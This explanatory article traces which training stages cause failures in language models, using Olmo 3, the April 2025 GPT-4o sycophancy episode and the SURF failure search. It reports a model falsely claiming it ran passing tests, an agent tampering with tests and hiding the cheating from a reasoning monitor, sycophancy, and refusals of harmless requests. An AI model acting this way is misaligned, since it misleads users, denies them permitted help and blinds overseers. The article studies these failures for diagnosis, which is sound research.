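# Tracing the origins of failures in language models trained in several stages

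## How a model is trained in stages, and what it means to find a failure's origin

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Developers train the model in stages, each with its own data and objective, and each later stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Early stages use enormous amounts of ordinary text, while later ones use example answers, comparisons between answers, and scores. If the finished model invents sources or helps with something it should refuse, the cause may lie in any of these stages, and the final parameters contain no record of which stage made which changes.

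Most companies publish little about their training stages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, are a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage in detail.

### From raw text to example answers

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time and money. The network predicts each next token in a text, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. No one has to grade the predictions, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, along with code and academic PDFs. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and many styles and opinions, but it continues text rather than answering questions,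 so it may well follow a question with more questions.

Ai2 then ran two shorter phases, which it counts as part of building the base model. The first, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The second extended the model to handle long documents. Post-training covers everything after the base model, but the midtraining data already included example answers from Tülu 3, Ai2's earlier post-training recipe, and long pieces of reasoning written by other models. A habit that seems to come from fine-tuning can therefore already be present in the base model.

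Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on text that pairs a prompt with an answer worth imitating. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's book about training runs that broke, Verma (2026) writes that this stage "teaches form", meaning that the model learns to answer prompts, to match the tone and layout of the examples, and to refuse where the examples refuse.

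OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company updates ChatGPT, says those examples can be "written by humans or existing models". For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before it answers, models did nearly all the writing. The 7B version learned from about 2.27 million examples. Some of the prompts came from people, such as those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Most of the answers came from two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For one large set of coding prompts, the team kept only answers that passed test cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A model trained to imitate another model's answers also picks up its quirks, so Ettinger and colleagues had to filter out answers that mention other developers. Before training the 32B version, they also removed answers in which the model goes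 by another model's name.

### From comparisons to scores

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, so the next stage works from comparisons. Preference data are pairs of answers to one prompt, with one answer marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people do the marking. The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number r, so that the probability of answer A beating answer B comes out as

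P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The language model now writes its own answers, called rollouts. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. For each answer, it computes log(π/π₀), where π is the probability the current model gives the answer and π₀ is the probability the model gave it at the start of the stage. Training raises this quantity for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The model learns whatever separates preferred from rejected answers across the dataset, including differences nobody meant to teach it.

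The Olmo 3 team trained its Think model with DPO on 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. Nobody compared the answers; the team assumed the larger model's answer was better. The improvement came from the contrast between the two answers. Continued supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered a development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

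Because of the same property, a model can also learn habits that nobody wants. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers directly, the team added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. Large models write longer answers than small ones, and model judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so both kinds of pair taught the model to be wordy as well as to answer well. To correct this, the team kept only those chat pairs whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

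Last comes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model writes a group of G rollouts for one prompt, a verifier gives each a score r, and the update for rollout i depends on its advantage,

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G).

This stage makes rollouts that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every rollout in the group scores the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A behaviour that never appears in a rollout cannot be rewarded, so this stage has to start from behaviours that earlier stages made possible.

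The verifier compares the result with a known answer for mathematics problems, runs tests for code, and checks each constraint for precise instructions. Verma distinguishes this training from preference training because the judge is a program rather than a learned model, but Olmo 3 uses both kinds of judge in a single training run. The roughly 105,000 prompts for the Think model include open-ended chat, which no program can check, so Qwen3 32B scored those answers from 0 to 1. The 7B model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, went from 77.9 after SFT to 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. In a side experiment that rewarded only instruction following, IFEval scores rose but chat quality fell. Training on the full mixture avoided that loss.

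OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals and gives them different weights. In the simplest form, the total is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, so an added term changes the relative influence of the existing ones. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was so sycophantic, or ready to tell people what they wanted to hear, that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

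### Origin as a counterfactual

With so many ingredients, "where did the failure come from?" needs a sharper form. The useful one is counterfactual: what would the model do had this stage, dataset or reward signal been absent? Write f(M) for the rate at which model M fails on a fixed set of prompts, and M′ for the model that the same training would have produced without ingredient c. The effect of c is then

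f(M) − f(M′).

If this is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, c is an origin of the failure, because without c the failure would have been absent or rarer. A failure can have several origins, and their effects may not add up to its total rate.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) frame the question this way for whole training stages in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*. They estimate the answer without retraining and use their estimates to find and remove spurious correlations in image classification and toxic text detection. Those settings are simpler than a chat model, but the same definition applies.

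Retraining with one ingredient removed or changed is called an ablation. "Without c" does not fully specify one. Researchers who delete a stage must decide whether to rerun the later ones, and those who delete a dataset must decide whether to replace it with other text. To test whether instruction and reasoning data belonged in midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained with and without them and held the total number of tokens constant, so that a shorter run could not explain the difference.

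Another ablation by the Olmo 3 team isolated the cause of an actual failure. Chat systems put special markers around each turn of a conversation, and the team tried midtraining on example conversations with and without them. Models trained with the markers kept printing them in their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. Few failures can be traced to a cause so clearly, and few ablations are so inexpensive. A full run of Olmo 3 Think 32B on 1,024 GPUs took about 47 days to produce the base model and nine more for post-training, which comes to some $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A well-funded group can afford to investigate questions about post-training data, but hardly anyone can afford to answer a question about pretraining data by starting over at that size.

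### Introducing, amplifying and failing to remove

Even with this definition, people who ask for "the stage responsible" may mean the stage that introduced the behaviour, the one that amplified it, or the one that should have removed it but did not. These can be different stages, as a hypothetical example will show.

A coding assistant cannot run programs, yet it sometimes ends an answer by claiming that it ran the tests and they all passed. The base model never does this. For supervised fine-tuning, the developer took example answers from another model that could run code, deleted the tool calls and left in the sentences reporting the results. In preference training, a model judge favoured answers that sounded verified. Reinforcement learning then included an honesty judge to penalise false statements, but a faulty script passed that judge only the code, not the prose around it.

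| Version of the invented model | False claims per 100 coding answers |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4 |
| After preference training | 30 |
| After reinforcement learning (released) | 29 |
| Full rerun without the borrowed answers | 1 |
| Full rerun with test claims equally common in preferred and rejected answers | 5 |
| Released recipe without reinforcement learning | 30 |
| Released recipe with the honesty judge reading whole answers | 2 |

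Supervised fine-tuning introduced the claim, and preference training amplified it. Someone who looked only for the biggest jump between checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) would identify only preference training as the origin. Both stages are origins under the counterfactual definition, because the failure nearly disappears without the borrowed answers and becomes much rarer without the judge's bias.

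Reinforcement learning is not an origin of the failure, because removing that stage hardly changes the failure rate. Its fault appears only when the model is compared with one whose reinforcement learning stage worked as the developer intended, and measuring the model cannot reveal what the developer intended. The fault still matters, because repairing the script is probably the quickest fix, while cleaning the example answers better protects the next model. If OpenAI's assessment is right, the GPT-4o episode was partly a failure of this third kind, because an existing check had weakened.

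### What open models make available

An outsider who has only a finished model can measure how often it fails but can compute almost none of the other rows in such a table. Researchers are usually in this position, as Ai2 noted in November 2026, because they often get the final parameters without the data, code or intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement uses the term "model flow" for every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency behind a model. Researchers can use checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared, data to find what could have taught it, and working training code to change an ingredient and rerun the stage.

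This is why public research on origins often uses the same few models. Tülu 3 supplied post-training data and methods that later Ai2 models reused. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents the OLMo 2 release, which included full training data, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Riedl's *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) used Olmo 3's open pretraining data to map which kinds of web document support social reasoning in the 7B model. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, traced part of a rise in compliance with harmful requests to individual preference pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not.

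Olmo 3 is a year old, and Ai2 extended it in December 2025 with the 32B Olmo 3.1 models. Ai2 announced no Olmo 4 between August and November 2026, and the Olmo 3 family is still the natural choice for anyone who wants to follow a general-purpose model through all its stages. Other fully open families include Stanford's Marin, the Swiss Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, presents five much smaller base models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The suite has no post-trained models, so researchers can't use it alone to study what preference training does. But pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single eight-GPU machine, so academic groups can afford to retrain it on different data to test where a failure came from, at least for failures that so small a model can exhibit. *Introducing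 DR Tulu 2*, which Ai2 published a day later, describes a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters.

Even in a fully open model like Olmo 3, some training examples were written by models whose own training data is closed. Qwen3, whose answers fill Olmo 3's preference data, comes from a developer that does not disclose its pretraining data, and GPT-4.1's training data is also undisclosed. A researcher can trace an odd habit in Olmo 3 to an example that one of these models wrote, but cannot search that model's training data for the habit's source. Olmo 3 Instruct also started its supervised fine-tuning from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so a fault in the Instruct model may come from data that its own recipe does not list. The Olmo 3 models are also far smaller and less capable than the leading commercial systems, so a finding about a 7B model's preference data is at best a hypothesis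 about theirs.

Tracing a failure in any of these models goes best in a certain order. It helps to understand first why responsibility is hard to divide between stages that build on one another. The investigator then makes the failure repeatable, rules out causes outside training, and finds out which features of the prompt switch it on and off. Comparing checkpoints and rerunning training to find the stage is worthwhile only after those steps. Within the stage, the investigator looks for the particular text, example answers, preference pairs or reward signals that caused the failure, and comparing the model's internals before and after may provide leads. All of this is faster if the developer kept the right records during training. A suspected cause remains unconfirmed until someone changes it, retrains the model and checks whether the failure goes away.

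## Why responsibility is hard to divide between stages

Each stage of training works on the model produced by the previous one, so its effect on a failure depends on what came before. If each stage instead added a fixed amount to the failure, we could divide responsibility by subtracting between checkpoints. For reinforcement learning, a formula describes this dependence exactly in an idealised case, and a little arithmetic with it is enough to undermine most simple methods of dividing responsibility.

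### A reward multiplies what is already there

The penalty that keeps a model near its starting version during reinforcement learning is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages log(π/π₀), the same comparison of current and starting probability that DPO uses, over the answers the model now gives. Training aims to make

average reward − β × KL divergence

as large as possible. The number β is the price of moving, so with a small β the model can change a great deal for a small gain in reward.

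Suppose training finds the best possible trade-off. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another then brings no gain, which means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer y. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. The formula is the same for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards from a program that checks answers, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. Only the source of r differs.

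If every flattering answer to a prompt earns the same reward, and every plain answer earns d less, the formula multiplies the odds of flattery over a plain answer by exp(d/β). With d = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that factor is e², or about 7.4.

Two things can go wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on gushing example answers may have raised the starting probability of flattery from 5% to 20%, and a faulty reward model may give flattery an advantage of 0.2 where it should give none. The probability of flattery after reinforcement learning is then:

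| Starting probability | No reward advantage | Reward advantage of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 28.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 64.9% |

The same faulty reward raises flattery by 23 points in the first model and 44.9 points in the second, so how much flattery it causes depends on the model it is applied to.

### Several correct ways to share the blame

The flattery rate is 64.9% in the worst case, and the counterfactual definition of an origin requires removing one fault at a time. Repairing only the reward lowers the rate to 20%, a drop of 44.9 points. Cleaning up only the example answers lowers it to 28%, a drop of 36.9 points. Both effects are real, and a developer could confirm either by retraining. But the two drops add up to 81.8 points, while the rate rose by only 59.9 points from the clean model to the worst case.

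Adding faults to the clean model has the opposite problem. The starting tendency alone adds 15 points and the reward fault alone adds 23, for a total of 38. The other 21.9 points appear only when both faults are present.

Measuring the model after each stage attributes 15 points to supervised fine-tuning and 44.9 to reinforcement learning, for a total of 59.9. This method assigns the whole interaction between the stages to whichever came last. Counting in the other order gives the same total but attributes 23 points to reinforcement learning and 36.9 to supervised fine-tuning.

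The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide a coalition's gains among its members. It averages each ingredient's contribution over every possible order of adding the ingredients. Here the starting tendency gets (15 + 36.9)/2, or about 26 points, and the reward fault gets (23 + 44.9)/2, or about 34.

| Accounting rule | Starting tendency | Reward fault | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
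| Remove each fault from the worst case | 36.9 | 44.9 | 81.8 |
| Add each fault to the clean case | 15.0 | 23.0 | 38.0 |
| Follow the order of training | 15.0 | 44.9 | 59.9 |
| Shapley value | about 26 | about 34 | 59.9 |

People like the Shapley split because its shares add up to the total and it favours neither stage. But the shares don't predict the result of any repair. Fixing the reward in the worst model would save 44.9 points, not the 34 that the split assigns to the reward. The split also depends on what counts as a faultless reward. In the table, the faultless reward is neutral about flattery. If the developer had meant to penalise flattery by 0.2, the reward's share of the blame would be 69% instead of 57%.

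Even the interaction depends on the choice of units. The formula multiplies odds, so in log-odds the two contributions add, with 1.56 from the starting tendency and 2 from the reward. The 21.9 points that belonged to neither fault come from measuring in percentages.

For someone repairing a model, the first row of the table is usually the useful one, because it gives the effect of each available fix on the current model. The full Shapley calculation also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a result for every combination of ingredients. That means four versions of the model for two ingredients and 1,024 for ten.

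### When training amplifies agreement

The example took the reward fault as given. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward learned from human preferences makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. For a single prompt, they showed that the rate of agreement changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the starting probability of agreeing with the user, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree, and m₀ is the same average over the answers that correct the user. (The paper's β is the inverse of this one.) Earlier stages influence the result through the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for a model that agrees 5% of the time and 0.16 for one that agrees 20% of the time. The factor is close to zero for a model that hardly ever agrees, so even a badly biased reward has very little to amplify.

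When β is large, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer scores higher on average, but when β is small, rare answers with very high scores can reverse it. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 0.5. Agreeing answers then score lower on average, 0.05 against 0.1. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, ideal training lowers that to 19.4% with β = 1 but raises it to 59.1% with β = 0.1. The two runs use the same data and reward model and differ only in β, a setting in the training script that an investigator looking for the dataset responsible could easily overlook.

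Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward's bias back to how raters compared answers that agree with answers that correct. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, it scores agreement higher on average whenever the average log-odds of preferring agreement in these pairs is above zero. That average can be negative even when a majority of raters prefers agreement in most pairs, because a single pair in which 98% reject the agreeing answer outweighs nine pairs in which 55% prefer it.

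To see how common the bias is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's hint at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers per prompt from a fine-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

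This is good evidence about the direction of the pressure but weaker evidence about its size in real training. The selection test involves no retraining, and the 128 scored answers came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a model would write without those instructions. The proofs assume that the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum.

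Shapira and colleagues also argue that the source must lie in the reward, because optimisation amplifies a bias without creating it. That goes too far as a general division of responsibility. Their formula contains p(1 − p), so an earlier stage that taught the model to correct people reliably would have prevented most of the rise under the same reward. Their proposed repair, which they have not tested in training, subtracts just enough from the reward for agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising, so it would not remove agreement learned in an earlier stage. In the flattery example, a penalty of 0.2 would return the worst model to its starting 20%, but the 15 points from the example answers would remain.

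### How a small change can have a large effect

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that the biggest change to the data or the reward is the most likely cause of a failure. A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its next output. Xu proved that a small change in the reward can make the best policy change abruptly whenever two or more choices tie for best.

In language tasks, different responses often earn the same score. If a grader checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, for example, a short solution and a long one both earn full marks. Even a tiny bonus for short solutions makes them the only best choice. If a model picks at random among ten tied choices, the smallest bonus for one of them moves 90% of the probability to that choice.

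The jump requires a policy that always maximises reward. Xu also showed that a bonus for randomness (an entropy term) removes it by limiting the change in the policy to at most the largest change in any reward divided by 2α(1 − γ), where α is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount on later rewards. The KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect in the tilting formula. For example, adding 0.001 to the reward for one of two equally likely answers raises its probability from 50% to 50.25% when β = 0.1, but to 99.995% when β = 0.0001. The jump is therefore a limiting case, and how close a real training run comes to it depends on how strongly the training penalises change.

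Xu looked for the effect in practice by training a 72-billion-parameter model on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each. A second version was trained the same way except that the safety reward model was slightly modified. A third used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. The second and third versions both differed markedly from the first on tests of safety and human values.

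The experiment compares single models, and Xu acknowledges that noise in training makes runs differ even when nothing is changed. Without repeated runs of the same recipe, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from removing the 200 prompts. Nobody knows how large a change in the effective reward their removal amounts to, either. The mathematics establishes that a small cause can have a large effect, but it is less certain that this happened here.

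### Hidden behaviour and inherited behaviour

Under the tilting formula, no finite reward can bring a probability down to zero. Suppose a developer notices the flattery and adds a signal that lowers the reward for flattering answers by 0.5 relative to other answers. With β = 0.1, a rate of 20% drops to about 0.17%, or one answer in 600. But if the signal penalises flattery in conversations about essays and not in conversations about business plans, the rate on business plans stays at 20%, and a test set full of essays won't reveal it.

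The suppressed flattery can also return if a later update weakens the signal that held it down. The update then looks like the origin of the flattery. By the counterfactual definition it is one origin, but so is the old fine-tuning data, which is easy to overlook.

Penalising the visible signs of a behaviour can make the behaviour harder to detect. Xu discusses an experiment at OpenAI in which Baker and colleagues trained an agent on coding tasks that it could pass by tampering with the tests. A monitor that read the agent's written reasoning caught almost all of the cheating. The researchers then trained an agent with a penalty for reasoning that set off the monitor. This agent passed more tests honestly, but it still cheated, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Anyone who tracked only the monitor's alarms across checkpoints would have concluded that the penalty had stopped the cheating.

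Responsibility can also extend to an older model's training when developers fine-tune a new model on the older one's answers, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a new model on answers from the model that flatters 64.9% of the time. If the new model imitates them faithfully, it starts its own reinforcement learning at about 64.9%, and a neutral reward leaves it there. Comparing the new model's checkpoints will correctly trace the flattery to supervised fine-tuning, but the reward fault that made the answers so flattering is in the older model's training, perhaps at another company. If the new model's reward has the same fault, flattery rises to 93.2%.

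### GPT-4o in April 2025

Each example so far has involved one or two faults, but commercial developers change many things at once. OpenAI did this in the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, very sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidates in slightly different ways and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong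 conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI released it despite their concerns.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

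The first public explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The programmer Simon Willison then published the old and new prompts side by side. The old one had an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one had an instruction to avoid flattery. This seemed to support McLaughlin's explanation, but Willison (2025) later added that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" phrase as the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt did reduce the flattery, but an instruction can suppress a behaviour that came from training, so nobody could tell from the fix where the problem had started.

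On April 29, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account three days later, the company blamed a weakened main reward signal. The update had included a new signal from users' clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, "among others". OpenAI thought the clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

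The tilting formula shows how several changes can together cancel the effect of a main reward signal, even if none of them looks harmful alone. Suppose flattery has a starting probability of 20% and the main signal gives it a disadvantage of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the model then flatters in 3.3% of answers. Now suppose three changes each reduce the disadvantage by 0.08. Any one of them raises flattery to 7.0%, which a team might not notice or might accept, but all three together raise it to 27.2%. The numbers are invented, but they match the pattern OpenAI described.

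OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, so its offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage. If training on clicks had taught the model to please people in the moment, it was bound to do well on a test that counted clicks. Expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on these numbers, and the company overruled them, which it later called "the wrong call".

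OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". It had seen cases in which the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad increase. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from teams inside the company, who reviewed what had gone into HH and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes training HH again without the new signal, which would settle the matter.

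The accounts also disagree on points that matter for the diagnosis. In its first explanation, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in its second it called the data an additional signal introduced in this update. Perhaps the company had previously used the data in some other way. OpenAI also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

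The version that OpenAI restored, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the click signal was new in April, it cannot explain the flattery in GG, so something older must have contributed. HH may have amplified an existing tendency, as the faulty reward did in the 20% model.

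Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' clicks and then optimised against it too hard. This is plausible, but Lambert relied on a close reading of the company's post-mortem and had no access to the model's training. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. The conjecture fits the ChatGPT episode, since the clicks come from the person who wrote the prompt, but nobody has tested it there.

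Outsiders can conclude that the April update as a whole made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's parameters as well as its prompt, users saw the difference within hours, and the company withdrew the update to restore the more balanced behaviour. But outsiders can't tell whether the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the change, or how much of it. That would require results from at least three more models, which the public accounts don't provide: the earlier model with only the new signal added, the updated model without that signal, and the updated model with the main signal back at its old strength.

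Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records in June 2026 on subjects including sycophancy. Those records may show which of these comparisons the company made. If it made none and did not keep the checkpoints and data needed to make them now, a subpoena cannot establish how responsibility divides between the stages.

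## Making the failure repeatable and ruling out causes outside training

An investigation usually starts with a single bad answer. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. One such reply proves that the model can fail, but to compare checkpoints we need the failure rate f(M) on a fixed set of prompts. We also need to know that the rate comes from the model's parameters and not from the instructions, software or tests around them, because developers have lost weeks to failures that were unrelated to training.

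### From one bad answer to a rate

Counting failures requires a rubric, a written rule for what counts as a failure. For answers that wrongly contradict the user, Murray and colleagues wrote a rubric that gives the highest failure scores to a model that rejects a true statement it should know. Pedantic corrections score lower, and correcting a false claim is not a violation. Even a careful rubric can contain mistakes. One of its examples treats it as plausible that Eli Whitney invented the light bulb, so a judge who followed the example might penalise a model for correcting a false premise.

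A model normally picks each token at random according to its probability, so an investigator has to run the same prompt many times. Small samples are most misleading when they contain no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. For n = 100, this chance is about 5% when p is 3%, so a hundred answers without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of one in 33. In general, n answers without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. In the earlier example, a penalty had reduced flattery to one answer in 600. A 100-answer test would miss it 85% of the time, and ruling out that rate would take about 1,800 answers without a failure.

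Comparing two models can take far more answers. At the usual 5% significance level, roughly 30 answers from each model give an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 4% from one of 30%. Distinguishing 29% from 30% under the same conditions takes about 33,000 from each. It therefore helps to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

These figures assume independent answers, but a hundred answers to one prompt are good evidence only about that prompt. With k prompts and m answers to each, the squared standard error of the average rate is

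V_between / k + V_within / (k × m).

V_between is the variance of the failure rate from prompt to prompt, and V_within is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt does not reduce the error from V_between. If half of all possible prompts always trigger the failure and the other half never do, a test with ten prompts has a standard error of 16 percentage points, whether the model answers each prompt once or a thousand times.

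Murray and colleagues asked Haiku dozens of versions of one sum, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "2+5=7?", which is an example of prompt sensitivity. Someone who had tried only the shorter version would have concluded that there was no failure to investigate.

### When the judge is wrong

With thousands of answers to score, investigators usually give the rubric to another language model. Suppose this judge catches a share s of the real failures and wrongly flags a share e of the good answers. The measured rate is then

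s × p + e × (1 − p).

If a grader flags 95% of failures (s) and 2% of acceptable answers (e), a true failure rate of 1% gives a measured rate of 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers are acceptable. If a training stage doubles the true rate to 2%, the measured rate rises to only 3.9%, an increase of about a third. To correct for this, people can estimate s and e by labelling a sample of flagged and unflagged answers by hand, then calculate the true rate as p = (measured rate − e) / (s − e).

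The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. Preference training often makes answers longer and more confident, and a judge may miss more mistakes when they are stated confidently. The measured failure rate would then fall between checkpoints even though the model failed just as often. The hand-labelled sample should therefore include answers from each checkpoint.

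### Searching for more cases with SURF

One failing prompt rarely shows how far a failure extends. Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find more failing prompts automatically. It needs only a rubric and a way to send prompts to the model, so it works on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

SURF searches over prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers took theirs from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Each round of the search has four steps:

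1. SURF picks up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It typically produces 360 prompts per round.
2. The target model answers each prompt, and a judge scores the answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means an unambiguous failure.
3. SURF adds the results to a list called the replay buffer and keeps only the highest-scoring entries, along with their attributes.
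4. Each attribute receives a weight equal to the total score of the buffer entries that have it. The next round picks attributes in proportion to these weights.

Suppose the buffer holds a formal yes/no question that scored 90, a formal physics question that scored 80 and an informal physics question that scored 40. Among these three attributes, "formal" has a weight of 170, "physics" 120 and "yes/no" 90, so SURF picks "formal" 45% of the time. Prompts that provoke failures thus become more common from round to round. A search is usually set to run for 20 rounds, though the scores tend to settle after 5 to 15. Because separate searches end up with different kinds of prompt, the researchers typically ran 15 in parallel and collected the best entries from all of them.

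The following table gives the percentage of 75 collected outputs that violated each rubric. The commercial models all date from 2025.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Task focus that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
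| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages describe what the search returned, not how often users encounter the failures. Fifteen searches of 20 rounds can generate 108,000 prompts, from which SURF returns 75 selected for their high scores. The 100% for Haiku means that SURF could fill its list with unwarranted refusals. Estimating how often Haiku refuses harmless requests in everyday use would require a sample of everyday prompts.

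Opus 4.5 did well on contradictions and refusals compared with the other models, but the researchers also used it as a judge, and a model may be lenient towards answers like its own. They told the judge to prefer surprising answers and realistic prompts, which helps a search but means that the scores don't measure severity alone.

A low percentage may mean only that the search failed. Murray and colleagues raise this possibility for mathematics, where either the models behave well or SURF works badly. SURF looks only for failures that someone has thought to describe in a rubric, and the team tested only single answers, not longer conversations. As written, the weighting formula also gives a weight of zero to any attribute absent from the buffer, so the search can never pick that attribute in later rounds. The first round picks at most 1,800 attributes, while Tülu 3's fine-tuning data contain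 about 940,000 prompts. Running 15 searches in parallel makes an oversight less likely, but all 15 can easily miss a rare trigger.

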